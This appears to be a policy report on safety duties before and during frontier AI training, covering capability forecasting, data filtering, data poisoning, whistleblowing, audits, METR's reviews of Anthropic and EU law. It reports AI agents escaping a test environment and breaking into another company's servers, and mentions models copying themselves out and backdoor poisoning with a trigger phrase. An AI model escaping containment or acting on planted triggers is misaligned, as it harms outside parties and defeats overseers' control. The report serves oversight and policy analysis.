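The simplest forecast starts with the previous model's results on tests of dangerous abilities. The developer estimates how much stronger the next model will be and adds a margin for error. This method is probably good enough if the previous model was no help with laboratory work and the next is a modest improvement. If the previous model came close to a capability threshold, a level at which the developer has promised to add safeguards or stop, any sensible margin will extend past it, so the developer should prepare as though the new model will cross the threshold.

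The improvement is hard to estimate because compute is only part of it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 in small experiments. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training was about 44 times as efficient in 2025 as in 2019, which is equivalent to nearly doubling the compute every year. A developer that trains a new model with the same compute as last year should therefore expect a stronger one. These experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the usual American threshold, so the figures for frontier runs could be quite different.

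Developers also train small models with the planned data and methods before the full run. These trials can reveal problems with the data or methods, but small models are too weak to show most dangerous abilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that models below 1.8 billion parameters did too badly on ordinary medical exam questions for such tests to be useful. Small trials can also underestimate a new method. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by 10 percent in a run of 10^20 FLOP but fourfold in a run of 10^25.

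Finally, the developer can commit to testing the model during the run. Before training starts, it writes down which checkpoints it will test, how it will test them, and what score will make it pause. It should also plan to fine-tune a copy of each checkpoint briefly before testing, since a raw checkpoint follows instructions poorly. The plan should also account for how long the tests take. In the five-week example run, if training continues during a one-week test that starts at the halfway point, the run will be 70 percent complete before the developer learns whether the checkpoint passed.

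### Scaling laws

Scaling laws give the most precise forecasts, but they predict a rather abstract quantity called "loss", which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Training reduces this loss. As *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains, the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50 percent chance would have a loss of 0.69. Loss calculated this way is also called log-perplexity.

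If a developer trains a series of models in the same way with more and more compute, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is never completely predictable. The developer fits the curve to its small runs to find E, A and α, then uses them to predict the large run's loss.

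Suppose, with invented numbers, that E is 0.50, α is 0.05, and a run of 10^24 FLOP reaches a loss of 0.90. Ten times as much compute multiplies the part above E by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89:

- 10^25 FLOP: 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.89 = 0.86
- 10^26 FLOP: 0.50 + 0.36 × 0.89 = 0.82

Each step costs ten times as much as the last and reduces the loss by slightly less. This pattern helps a company decide whether a $167 million run is worth the money, but it is much less useful for predicting whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

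One problem is that dangerous subjects make up too little of the text to noticeably affect the average loss. Suppose one token in 100,000 concerns the practical details of making a pathogen more dangerous, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1. The probability the model gives the right token rises from about 5 percent to 37 percent, but its overall loss falls by only 0.00002.

The developer could forecast the loss on virology papers alone. This might well work, because Rathi and Radford found that loss on medical text follows a predictable curve. But predicting the text of a paper is different from helping someone in a laboratory. If a task has ten steps that all have to go right, a model with a 70 percent chance at each step completes the task 3 percent of the time, while one with a 95 percent chance completes it 60 percent of the time. Gradual progress on the steps can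 therefore look like a sudden jump in the finished task. To predict when the jump will come, the developer needs results from models that could already do part of the task, and it has no such results for a new kind of danger.

Post-training makes the forecast less accurate. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training but doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

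### The fall in loss in 2026

Outsiders had little data on frontier models' loss until OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record in late November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the other methods of building AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict data, and proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Each model's loss was measured on the same code, which OpenAI had held back from training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that the models gave the right token therefore rose from 37 percent to 40 and then 47 percent.

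Most of this progress came in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as four to ten.

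Extending the old trend to forecast OpenAI's next models would have been badly wrong. Even if the forecast had allowed a margin of three times the usual yearly improvement, the loss would have passed that margin in about five months at the new rate. The scaling law above doesn't predict this acceleration either. It implies that loss falls more and more slowly if compute grows at a steady rate. A sudden acceleration requires much faster growth in compute, or a change in data or methods that gives the curve new constants.

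The 2026 drop may have a mundane explanation. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, some of the drop is catching up, and the pace may not last. That would be reassuring about the long-term trend but not about forecasts for a particular run. Outsiders' forecasts would still have failed, while OpenAI's own staff would have known that a much better recipe was coming. A useful forecast therefore has to start from the planned compute, data and methods rather than the date. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute in place of dates, which would help show how much of the drop came from larger runs.

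Loss has tracked ability only loosely. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its index of model abilities to April 2024, while loss was nearly flat. Loss then fell quickly in 2026, but the capability indices from Epoch AI and METR show no matching change in trend, according to Techkoll. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs to work through a problem, which loss on single tokens does not measure.

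A developer watching only the loss would have missed the rise of reasoning models and then perhaps overestimated the effect of the 2026 improvements. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He may be right, but a safety team needs to know which capabilities to expect. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who complained that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

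### What a safety case could claim before training

A developer can organise this sort of indirect evidence in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system or activity is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). An operator typically starts a safety case early in development and revises it until the system goes out of service.

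Safety cases for frontier AI have mostly dealt with release. Feakins and colleagues think this misses the point of the method. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument for flying it. An AI developer that argues only from tests of the finished model leaves out its choices about data and training, some of which it can no longer change.

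Before training, a developer could often support a safety case claiming that "it is acceptably safe to start this run and continue to the first checkpoint test", but it has no realistic way to show that "this model will be safe". To support the narrower claim, it could show that the cluster is secure, that engineers have practised stopping a run, that it has filtered the data, and that qualified people will test the checkpoint. It could also use a scaling law to predict that the first checkpoint will be weaker than an existing model that passed its tests, which is the one use of scaling laws here that works fairly well. For this comparison to mean much, the two models would need similar data and methods, and the checkpoint would need to have had no more reinforcement learning than the older model.

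The case could not include a claim that the finished model will lack a dangerous ability, or that its refusals will survive tampering. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a case can rest on direct measurements of the system when uncertainty is low, but may have to rest on structural and theoretical arguments when it is very high. A case written before training rests largely on such arguments, so the developer should state in it what would overturn it. For instance, if the loss falls well below the forecast in the second week, the assumption about the first checkpoint no longer holds, and the developer should test early.

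Researchers disagree about whether developers should write a separate "pretraining safety case". Feakins and colleagues object that it would split up decisions that belong together, since the right data filter depends on how the developer plans to release the model. The objection is reasonable, but a developer could avoid the problem by treating the early version as the first part of a single document. A more worrying possibility is "paper safety", safety engineers' term for a document that merely approves a decision the company has already made. AI makes such documents easier to produce. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI-generated documents can look coherent when no human understands the system, and propose testing whether the decision-maker can explain and challenge the argument.

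### How data filtering works

Filtering is the safeguard that belongs most clearly before training, because knowledge is very hard to remove once a model has learned it. Rathi and Radford note that a few steps of fine-tuning can defeat current methods of "unlearning", which try to erase knowledge from a finished model. An attacker has less to recover if the model never read the material.

The most detailed public account of a filter built for this purpose is O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, a study by the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It proceeded as follows:

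1. The team chose a target, which was knowledge close to what a biological attacker would need but harmless enough to study. They measured it with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions on subjects such as dual-use virology.
2. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects, to make a list of suspicious words.
3. Software searched every training document for the words. It kept those with fewer than two matches, which were about 92 percent of the main dataset.
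4. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and estimated the probability that each contained the target knowledge. The pipeline removed those above a set threshold.
5. The team trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass through their smaller datasets, so that they read as many tokens as the unfiltered model, 550 billion.

They then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had caught. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the target subjects, and the team saw no decline in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, while safeguards added after training failed at least ten times sooner.

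The whole filtering process took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. For the 20 trillion tokens in the example run, the same process would take about 105,000 chip-hours and cost $210,000 at $2 per chip-hour, roughly 0.13 percent of the cost of the run. A frontier developer would spend more because it would want better classifiers and more expert labelling, but it would still struggle to argue under Learned Hand's formula that filtering was too expensive.

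The protection is less impressive in absolute terms. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about nine hours on one H100 and costs less than $20. The same run on a model with a trillion active parameters would cost about $2,500. A criminal group could afford either. The larger obstacle is finding that much relevant text and knowing how to use it, but a state laboratory could probably do both.

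### Newer experiments

In 2025 Anthropic also trained models from scratch after using a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced the model's accuracy above random guessing on questions about these weapons by about a third. Rathi and Radford cite the experiment alongside *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that filtering works. Filtering does work, but a developer that needed to rule out serious help with a weapon could hardly rely on a reduction of a third.

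Rathi and Radford's own method filters individual tokens, because a model can learn from fragments. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but some contained short French phrases, and the model picked up basic French. A developer who removes every such fragment by deleting whole documents also deletes a lot of harmless text. Token filtering keeps the document and either hides the unwanted tokens from the model or stops it from learning to predict them.

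They tested this by trying to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology, since their models, at 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities. An unfiltered model could match the largest token-filtered model's loss on medical text with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they filtered whole documents instead, the unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth of the compute. On medical exam questions the token-filtered model did about as well as chance, while its scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall.

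The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because frontier models are much larger. But even the *Deep Ignorance* models used about 4,400 times less compute than the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Nobody has published a comparison of filtered and unfiltered models at the frontier, which would require a company to pay to train the same model twice.

In more recent work, *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered data and added training steps that pushed them away from predicting medical text. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as with filtering alone to make a 1-billion-parameter model match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. Stronger suppression also did more damage to the knowledge the developer wanted to keep, but this trade-off improved as the models grew.

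*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes training the model on the dangerous material instead of filtering it out, but steering what it learns into a designated set of weights, which the developer then removes. This method handles mislabelled documents better than filtering does. It might also suit a developer that wants to keep the full model for a few vetted biologists, but that version would need the strictest security.

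Most of these methods are not yet common practice. Rathi and Radford say that most frontier laboratories do basic filtering for safety. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work. Developers of biological models have gone further. Evo 2's developers trained it on genomes but excluded those of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). That paper describes it as an open question whether the results from language models apply to biological ones.

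### Where filtering fails

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, helped. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the information. A company that runs the model on its own servers can screen the searches and the answers. It can't do that when others run the model from published or stolen weights, which is when filtering is most valuable.

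*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds that filtering out an entire field of science can give lasting protection, but filtering out niche topics or general tendencies such as toxicity does not. However, filtering out a whole field also removes knowledge that people need. A model that knows no virology will be little help to vaccine researchers as well as terrorists. After token filtering, Rathi and Radford's model was ten times less likely to answer ordinary health questions correctly.

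Classifiers also make mistakes, and when dangerous documents are rare, most of the documents a classifier deletes can be harmless. Suppose a dataset has 10 billion documents, 100,000 of which are dangerous, and a classifier catches 99 percent of those while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It misses 1,000 dangerous documents and deletes about 100 million harmless ones. Using a word search first, as in *Deep Ignorance*, reduces the number of harmless documents that reach the classifier, but dangerous documents with unusual vocabulary won't reach it either. Rathi and Radford found that a developer can compensate for a poor classifier by setting it to delete more, though this also removes more good text.

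Tools also differ in what they classify as harmful. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audited several tools against human judgements and found sentences that the training-data filters kept but two safety classifiers labelled unsafe. Human annotators wanted to keep 76 sentences because they gave practical advice, including one with useful information for people with a medical condition. A developer that chooses an existing tool is therefore also choosing whose idea of harm to apply.

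Deleting text may also reduce a model's performance. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested filters that remove low-quality text rather than dangerous text. With enough training, models trained on the unfiltered data outperformed those trained on any filtered version. This is only a mild warning for safety filtering, because some of those filters removed far more text than a safety filter does. One left only 2.1 percent of the original data, whereas the strictest *Deep Ignorance* filter removed less than a tenth of the documents.

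The hardest objection to answer is that a strong model might infer the dangerous material a filter removed from the harmless data that remains. *Open Technical Problems* lists this as an unresolved question and cites experiments in which models inferred facts that no single document had stated. Larger models are presumably better at this. Filtering is still relevant to the legal definitions of harm, even though they exclude publicly available information and a filter mostly removes public documents. The help that counts is the model's own contribution, such as working out why an experiment failed, and a model with no background in the subject should be worse at giving it.

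### Poisoned documents

Developers also have to worry about material that someone deliberately added to the data. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censorship, warns that a government could use the same filters to remove facts it dislikes. The government could also alter public data to influence other companies' models without those companies knowing.

An attacker may need very little text to do this. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents, designed to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, so the larger models were no harder to poison, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.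 If each document has 1,500 tokens, 250 of them would make up about one token in 53 million of the example run's 20 trillion.

Gibberish is harmless, and nobody knows whether 250 documents could make a trillion-parameter model do something more complicated, such as sabotaging code. Later training might also remove the effect. Still, almost anyone could publish a few hundred web pages, and a filter for dangerous subjects isn't designed to remove pages that appear to be about something else.

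The developer therefore needs to know where its data came from as well as what it contains. It can record the source and date of every document, favour sources that strangers cannot easily edit, and keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved dataset to detect later changes. It can also restrict who may alter the data, just as it restricts who may copy the weights. The records are much easier to create during collection than to reconstruct afterwards. If someone discovers a poisoned source four weeks into a training run, the developer can use the records to identify which checkpoints were saved before the model trained on that source.

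## Who is responsible inside the company and who checks

A developer can keep perfect records of its training data and still train on a poisoned source if nobody is responsible for checking the records. The organisational measures in a pre-training duty exist to prevent this, and they depend on one another. The company needs a protocol specific enough that violations can be identified, a senior person who answers for it, staff who can object, and someone outside the company who checks that it is followed. All of this has to be in place before training starts, because a run can finish in the time it takes to hire an auditor.

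### A protocol that someone can break

In SB 1047, the California Legislature required rules objective and detailed enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. A vague rule for stopping a training run might read: "We will pause training if our evaluations raise significant safety concerns." If the company gets a worrying result and keeps training, it can say the concerns were not significant. Nobody can prove that it broke the rule, not even an employee who is sure that it did.

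An auditable version might read:

> At 25, 50 and 75 percent of the planned compute, the evaluation team will fine-tune a copy of the latest checkpoint, run the tests in Appendix B, and send the scores to the head of safety within seven days. If any score exceeds its limit, the engineer on duty will stop the run within an hour. The run may restart only with the head of safety's written approval.

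An auditor can check every part of the safety plan against timestamps, test logs and a signature. Most of the plan's benefit probably comes from writing it, because the developer has to choose the tests, set the limits and appoint the people responsible before the training run starts.

Precise rules can still be bad rules. Seven days is a fifth of the five-week example run, so the scores from the last test may arrive when training is 95 percent complete. Precise rules also miss unforeseen events. Appendix B has no score, for example, for a partly trained model breaking out of its test environment, so the protocol also needs a general power to stop the run for any serious reason.

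The newer state laws are less demanding. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, and a company could write ten paragraphs that commit it to very little. In California, the officials implementing SB 53 can still choose how detailed a framework should be, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

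### A senior person who answers for it

SB 1047 would have put "senior personnel" in charge of compliance with the protocol, so a company could have given the job to a committee without making any one member accountable. The bill did not expressly give these people the power to stop a training run. It addressed their authority only through the yearly audit, which would have had to assess their "empowerment" as well as their appointment.

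The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The signatory would have had to describe how they verified compliance and which materials they reviewed, and so disclose if the review was cursory. The statement also had to assess the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm. These are good requirements, but the statement was not due until after the model's first use or release, so nobody would have had to sign one before training began.

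A developer could require one named person to sign off on each training run before it starts. That person should see test results directly and be free to refuse. The chief technology officer is an awkward choice because they may also be responsible for delivering the model on time.

A failure here may not look dramatic. Suppose a checkpoint test is overdue in the third week of a training run. The head of safety asks the research team to wait, and the team replies that idle chips cost $4.8 million a day. Nobody has written down who decides, so the run continues by default.

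### Staff who can object

The people who run the tests and the cluster are the most likely to notice a broken rule. Before model training begins, they need contracts that do not bar them from speaking up, a way to report problems, and to be told clearly about both.

SB 1047's whistleblower section prohibited developers from stopping employees who wanted to take concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, and from retaliating against those who did. An employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer was violating its safety duties or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. "Employee" included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. A worker who suffered retaliation could ask a court for an injunction.

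The developer also had to run an anonymous internal reporting process, keep the records for seven years, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors whom the complaint did not implicate. Anyone who made a report would have received an update at least monthly. Monthly updates are slow for a training run, since an engineer who reported a problem on the first day of a five-week run might not have heard back until day 30, with 86 percent of the training finished.

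SB 53 protects fewer people, because its special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Illinois uses the same definition. Its protections begin on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A cluster engineer who finds that the emergency stop has never worked may not qualify, because managing those risks is not her job. General whistleblower laws might still protect her, particularly if the company has violated a statute.

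Under the Illinois act, a covered employee can report a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Both are harder to show before training, because the model that might be dangerous does not exist yet and the company cannot breach its framework if the framework does not cover that period. SB 1047 avoided this problem by making the missing safeguard itself a violation. The Illinois bill, as engrossed, also does not fine companies for retaliation and creates no right for individuals to sue, so a dismissed employee would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

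### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows how difficult this can be. News broke on 1 October 2026 that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups on 8 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), and the company replied the next day.

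OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what the researchers had shared.

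Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with the evaluation group METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident, revealed in July, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. The letter says Balesni, who worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. They also fear that the way the company has talked about the dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

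Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers sent. But on either account, the company and its staff disagreed about what employees could tell an evaluator the company had invited. A protocol could settle this before training by listing what staff may share with evaluators and who must approve anything else.

The whistleblower laws would probably not have helped. SB 1047 protected reports to two state offices. SB 53 and the Illinois act also protect reports to federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but none of the three lists private evaluators such as METR. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to give their auditors and assessors access to personnel, which should at least make it harder to punish an employee for answering their questions.

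### Compliance audits and adequacy assessments

Outside reviewers can check whether the company followed its framework or whether the framework is good enough. Under the invented stopping rule, a compliance auditor would pass the company after confirming that the team ran three tests and reported each within seven days. A reviewer assessing adequacy would object that the last result arrives when the run is nearly over.

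| Check | Developers covered | Main question | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 audit (vetoed) | All developers of covered models | Did the developer meet its safety duties, including reasonable care? | Yearly |
| Illinois audit (from January 2028) | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Did it publish the required documents and follow its framework? | Yearly |
| FRONTIER Act audit (pending) | Large frontier developers | Did it follow its framework? | Yearly |
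| FRONTIER Act verification (pending) | Very large frontier developers | Are its framework and safeguards good enough? | At least every six months |

SB 1047 required the auditor to check compliance with all of section 22603, including its duties of reasonable care, which would have been hard to do without judging whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable. But the bill described the audit report as an assessment of the developer's "steps to comply", so a cautious auditor might have listed the steps and avoided that judgement.

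Illinois is the first state to require an audit of this kind. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the audit duty starts in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor needs access to technical experts in frontier model safety. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

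These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses the auditor. The auditor presumably wants to be hired again next year, so it has little reason to challenge the developer over a vague clause.

The yearly compliance audit in the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act closely follows the Illinois model. The Act's second layer, assessment by independent verification organisations, is more ambitious. Before an organisation could assess anyone, the Commerce Department would have to license it, approve its proposed methods, and find it independent of the AI industry as a whole. The organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had recommended adequate fixes and the developer had failed to make them.

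That gives assessors a reason to speak up, perhaps even to recommend too much. But very large developers would still choose and pay their assessor, and the bill would give it nearly complete immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. SB 1047, by contrast, would have allowed fines for auditors who broke its rules intentionally or recklessly. Some protection makes sense, since few organisations would vouch for a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But with immunity this broad, the main threat to an assessor is losing its licence, and the government may be reluctant to revoke it if few other organisations can do the work. Apparently for this reason, the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the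 number of assessors and their capacity.

### Runs that fall between reviews

All these checks happen every year or every six months, while the example run takes five weeks. If an auditor visits on one day a year, the chance that the visit falls during a given run is 5 in 52, or about 10 percent. With a visit every six months, it is 19 percent. Otherwise, the run starts and finishes between visits.

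A later audit is still useful. If the developer must keep dated records, an auditor can establish months afterwards that it had no working shutdown mechanism when training began, and a company that expects this has a reason to build one. But the auditor cannot stop a run that has already finished, and a new entrant may finish training before any audit duty applies. In Illinois, that duty begins no earlier than 90 days after a company qualifies as a large frontier developer. Even if it qualified on the first day of a five-week run, training would end almost eight weeks before it had to hire an auditor.

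The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this. The bill would require an assessor to file an extra report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, and would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security order an additional assessment at any time. However, starting a new training run would not automatically trigger either. The Under Secretary would need to know a run was coming, but developers would not have to include training plans in their yearly registration.

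A short readiness check before each large run would be a sensible addition. The outsider would confirm that the protocol is final, that someone has tested the stop mechanism, and that the responsible people are in their posts. This might take a few days, and it would not require anyone to predict the model's capabilities.

Periodic reviews should continue alongside it, because some risks build up across a company rather than in one model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its pilot assessment of AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a June progress report, METR (2026) concluded that regular assessments of a whole company look much more promising for misalignment risks than checking a single model at release.

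### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's risk reports provide the best public evidence of how such checking works. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the section in the February 2026 edition did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version as the two had discussed, so the review evidently had some influence even though METR is an outside reviewer with no legal powers.

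The next edition, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), covered the company's models as of 15 July and included a review by Claude, its own AI. METR published its first review of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples omitted from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

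A compliance audit could easily miss this kind of finding. A company can follow every step of its framework and be safe mainly because its models are still too weak to do much damage, which is little reassurance if it is about to train a stronger one.

The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The review appeared almost 14 weeks after the date it covered, long enough for two complete runs like the example.

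METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, and it reached a more worrying result. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. In a companion assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument.

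Anthropic is also moving towards continuous checking. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it could not veto their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in September that all frontier companies admit embedded evaluators, who would examine training pipelines as well as finished models. Embedded evaluators could notice a training run that starts between reviews.

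*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

The October review suggests that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic in public, so the complaint about closeness seems overstated. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, is harder to dismiss. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. If METR's staff found that Anthropic was about to start a run without a working shutdown mechanism, they could tell the company and perhaps the public,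 but they could not stop the run.

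## What current laws and pending bills require before and during training

METR cannot stop Anthropic from starting a training run, but a government could if a law made certain safeguards a condition of training, as SB 1047 would have done.

Current laws mostly impose continuing duties on large developers, such as following a published framework or reporting incidents. These duties apply during a training run as they do to the company's other work, but starting the run is not itself a violation. This matters most for a company's first very large run, because some continuing duties begin only after a grace period, and the run may be over by then.

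### The European Union and South Korea

EU law comes closest to a duty that starts before training. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin when its large pre-training run starts, so the duties apply from that day. Nobody can evaluate the model at that point, but the developer must already have security in place and some assessment of the risks the run may create.

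According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission's AI Act guidelines treat a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle, not as the creation of a new model. The developer's duties therefore apply continuously, even if it adds a large round of reinforcement learning a year later.

The earliest deadline is for notifying the European Commission. A developer must do this within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, and the notice must include the estimated compute and how it was estimated. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a duty to notify "when developing" such a model. The notice does not require the Commission's approval, so the developer can start training without waiting for a reply.

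Companies that have signed the Code of Practice must also finish the framework within four weeks of giving notice. Whether that deadline falls before training depends on how early the company could foresee passing the threshold. If a company reserves its chips three months before the five-week example run, its notice is due within two weeks and its framework within six, about seven weeks before training starts. If a company instead plans a smaller run and decides to expand it a week before the start, its notice is due one week into training and its framework four weeks later, on the last day of the run.

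This problem mainly affects newcomers. An established signatory already has a framework and must reassess it at least once a year, taking into account the models it expects to develop over the next 12 months. It must reassess the framework sooner if it can foresee that a change in its methods will make a risk unacceptable.

Several parts of the framework required by the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* are useful before a training run. The developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, and explain its assumptions. It must state who is responsible for managing the risks and whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed with development. It must also choose and justify "trigger points" for lighter tests during development, which can be dates, amounts of training compute or stages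 of the work. The developer must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of completing the framework.

The Code sets no minimum number of trigger points. A company could schedule a single test halfway through the run, and the AI Office would have to argue that one was too few. If a light test gives a worrying result, the developer may have to do a broader or deeper assessment before the model is finished.

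The security duties during training are more concrete. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories must at least protect their models from non-state outside attackers and from insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself to outside systems. This is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. Developers can add stricter measures as a model progresses. If someone steals the weights, the developer has five days to report it.

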